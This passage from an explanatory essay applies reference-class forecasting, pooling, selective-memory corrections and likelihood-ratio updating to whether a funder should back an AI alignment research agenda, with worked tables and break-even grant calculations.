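| Class | Record | Estimate with *k* = 8 | Estimate with *k* = 35 |
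|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo and the Manhattan Project | 2 successes out of 2 | 28% | 15% |
| Finished alignment agendas | 0 out of 10 | 4.4% | 7.8% |

Pooling brings the Apollo figure down from 75% to 28% or less, and gives alignment a rate above zero without assuming that the next agenda starts with an even chance. But the funder needs several classes with comparable counts to estimate *v*. Definitions of success in existing counts range from avoiding cancellation to transforming an industry, so the differences between the counts mostly reflect the definitions. For now, the funder has to guess *k*, and it makes sense to try more than one value.

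Partial pooling corrects for having few cases in a reference class, but not for choosing Apollo and the Manhattan Project in hindsight, because the formula treats them as random draws from their class.

### Correcting the 75%

If people remember successes more often than failures, the formula for selective memory corrects the remembered odds by dividing them by *s*/*f*, where *s* and *f* are now the shares of successes and failures that people remember. The 75% corresponds to odds of 3. At a ratio of 18, as in the earlier example of a hundred programs, the corrected odds are 3/18, which is a probability of about 14%.

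The right ratio for projects as large as Apollo is probably lower, since they are hard to forget. Adding the three Moon programs that ended without a landing lowers Laplace's estimate to 43%, as a ratio of 4 would. For small research programs, the ratio could be far higher. The table shows how the correction changes the averages when the other two classes stay at 10% and 1%.

| Ratio *s*/*f* | Apollo class | Simple average | Geometric average of odds |
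|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 75% | 29% | 13% |
| 4 | 43% | 18% | 8.6% |
| 18 | 14% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Without the correction, the choice of averaging rule changes the answer by 16 percentage points. With the correction, at a ratio of 18, the choice changes the answer by 3 points, so it is worth looking for forgotten failures before arguing about how to average. The other two classes may need correcting too, since people also forget some unsolved problems, but nobody knows by how much.

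### What a program's own results add

So far the funder has used nothing about the agenda except its resemblance to other programs. Its results should then move the estimate. The usual tool is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result would be if the program were going to succeed with how probable it would be if the program were going to fail:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

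Suppose the researchers promise that within 18 months they will explain everything a small neural network does. The funder thinks 60% of agendas that eventually succeed would keep this promise, compared with 15% of those that eventually fail. Keeping the promise then has a likelihood ratio of 60/15, or 4, and missing it has a ratio of 40/85, or about 0.47.

| Prior | After meeting the promise | After missing it |
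|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 5.4% | 19% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 31% | 5.0% |
| 75% | 92% | 59% |

One good result changes the estimate a lot, but not enough to settle the dispute over reference classes. The odds at 10% are 11 times the odds at 1%, so moving from the lower prior to the higher takes a combined likelihood ratio of 11. Two independent results like this one, each with a ratio of 4, would be more than enough because their combined ratio is 16. Moving from 1% to 75% takes a ratio of 297, or five such results. An agenda rarely produces five independent tests of its main idea, because experiments by the same team on similar networks tend to succeed or fail together.

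The 15% needs the most careful checking, because a team whose research is going badly may still choose an easy network or publish only its best result. If 40% of failing agendas could report such a success, the ratio would drop from 4 to 1.5, and the report would raise a 10% prior only to about 14%. Agreeing on the test before the work begins helps keep the ratio high. The funder should also avoid counting the same fact twice. If the agenda is in a class because it is small and theoretical, the funder has already taken its size into account.

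The order of averaging and updating can also change the result. Updating the estimate from each of the three classes separately and then taking an arithmetic average with equal weights gives 42%. The correct figure is 62%, because a good result is also evidence that the agenda belongs in the more promising class, whose weight should rise. Averaging first and then updating is safer. Geometric averaging gives 37% in either order.

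If the only new evidence is the researchers' own forecast, the funder can use a correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed. As Theising explains, it moves an expert's forecast towards the class average, and moves it further the less well the expert's past forecasts matched what happened. If the researchers say 40%, the class average is 10% and the correlation between such forecasts and outcomes is 0.2, the corrected estimate is 10% + 0.2 × (40% − 10%), or 16%. Nobody knows the correlation for alignment researchers because hardly any of their forecasts have outcomes yet.

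There is some evidence for combining a reference class with details of the case. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study in which a combined forecast had a smaller error than either a reference class or a model of the project alone. But the study used simulated decisions, in which the researcher controls how good the model is.

### When the choice of class changes the decision

Suppose success would be worth 50 times the cost of the grant. The grant then breaks even at a 2% chance of success. Its expected return on each £1 is £37.50 at a 75% chance, £5 at 10% and 50p at 1%, so the expected return is below the cost only for the lowest class. Every average in the table of corrections is above 2%, so the funder can approve the grant without deciding how to average the classes or how many failures people have forgotten.

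Even a fairly pessimistic funder could approve the grant. A funder who dismisses Apollo and is choosing between the 10% and 1% classes breaks even with only a little over 11% of the weight on the 10% class. To reject the grant, the funder has to be almost sure that the agenda is like the hardest problems.

The choice of class matters when the break-even chance falls between the estimates that people seriously defend. If success were worth 1,000 times the cost, the break-even chance would be 0.1% and all three classes would support the grant. If it were worth five times the cost, the break-even chance would be 20% and only the Apollo class would support the grant, provided the ratio used to correct it for forgotten failures was below 12. Other uses of the money also raise the threshold, so if the funder could get £3 of value for each £1 elsewhere, the agenda would need a 6% chance. With the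 Apollo class corrected by a ratio of 18, the simple average of 8.4% is above that threshold but the geometric average of 5.4% is below it, so the funder would have to choose between the two averaging rules.

Mistaking the field's chance of success for the agenda's could matter even more. If the 10% is the field's chance, and this agenda is one of sixty equally promising ones, the grant is far below break-even unless the agenda also helps the others.

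Funders can also be too cautious. Cantarelli and colleagues report on a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Using a reference class to forecast their costs would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall improvement in results. The danger is greater with moonshots, because rejecting one success can lose more than funding dozens of failures.

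A funder who can't choose between a 10% and a 1% prior may be able to pay in stages. Suppose the first 18 months cost a tenth of the full grant and end with the test described above. At a 1% prior, paying the whole grant at once loses half the money on average, while paying for the first stage and continuing only if the test succeeds gains about 6% of the full grant on average. At a 10% prior, the chance of success is still 5% after a failed test, so the funder would continue either way. The first stage is therefore worth paying for at either prior, and the funder needs to choose between them only if the test fails.

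The choice of reference class often matters less when the funder is choosing between two agendas. If both deserve the same prior, cost the same, and would be worth the same if they succeeded, the one with the stronger evidence is the better choice at any prior. For example, agenda A with a likelihood ratio of 4 would be a better choice than agenda B with a ratio of 2.

| Prior | Agenda A | Agenda B |
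|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 31% | 18% |
| 75% | 92% | 86% |

A is more likely to succeed than B in every row, but as the prior rises, A goes from nearly twice as likely to less than 10% more likely. If success with B would be worth one and a half times as much as success with A, A is still the better grant at a prior of 1% or 10%, but B is better at 75%. When both chances are low, the prior nearly cancels out of the comparison, so a funder can rank moonshots fairly well without knowing whether the typical one has a 1% or a 10% chance. The funder still needs to know which is closer to decide how many to fund.
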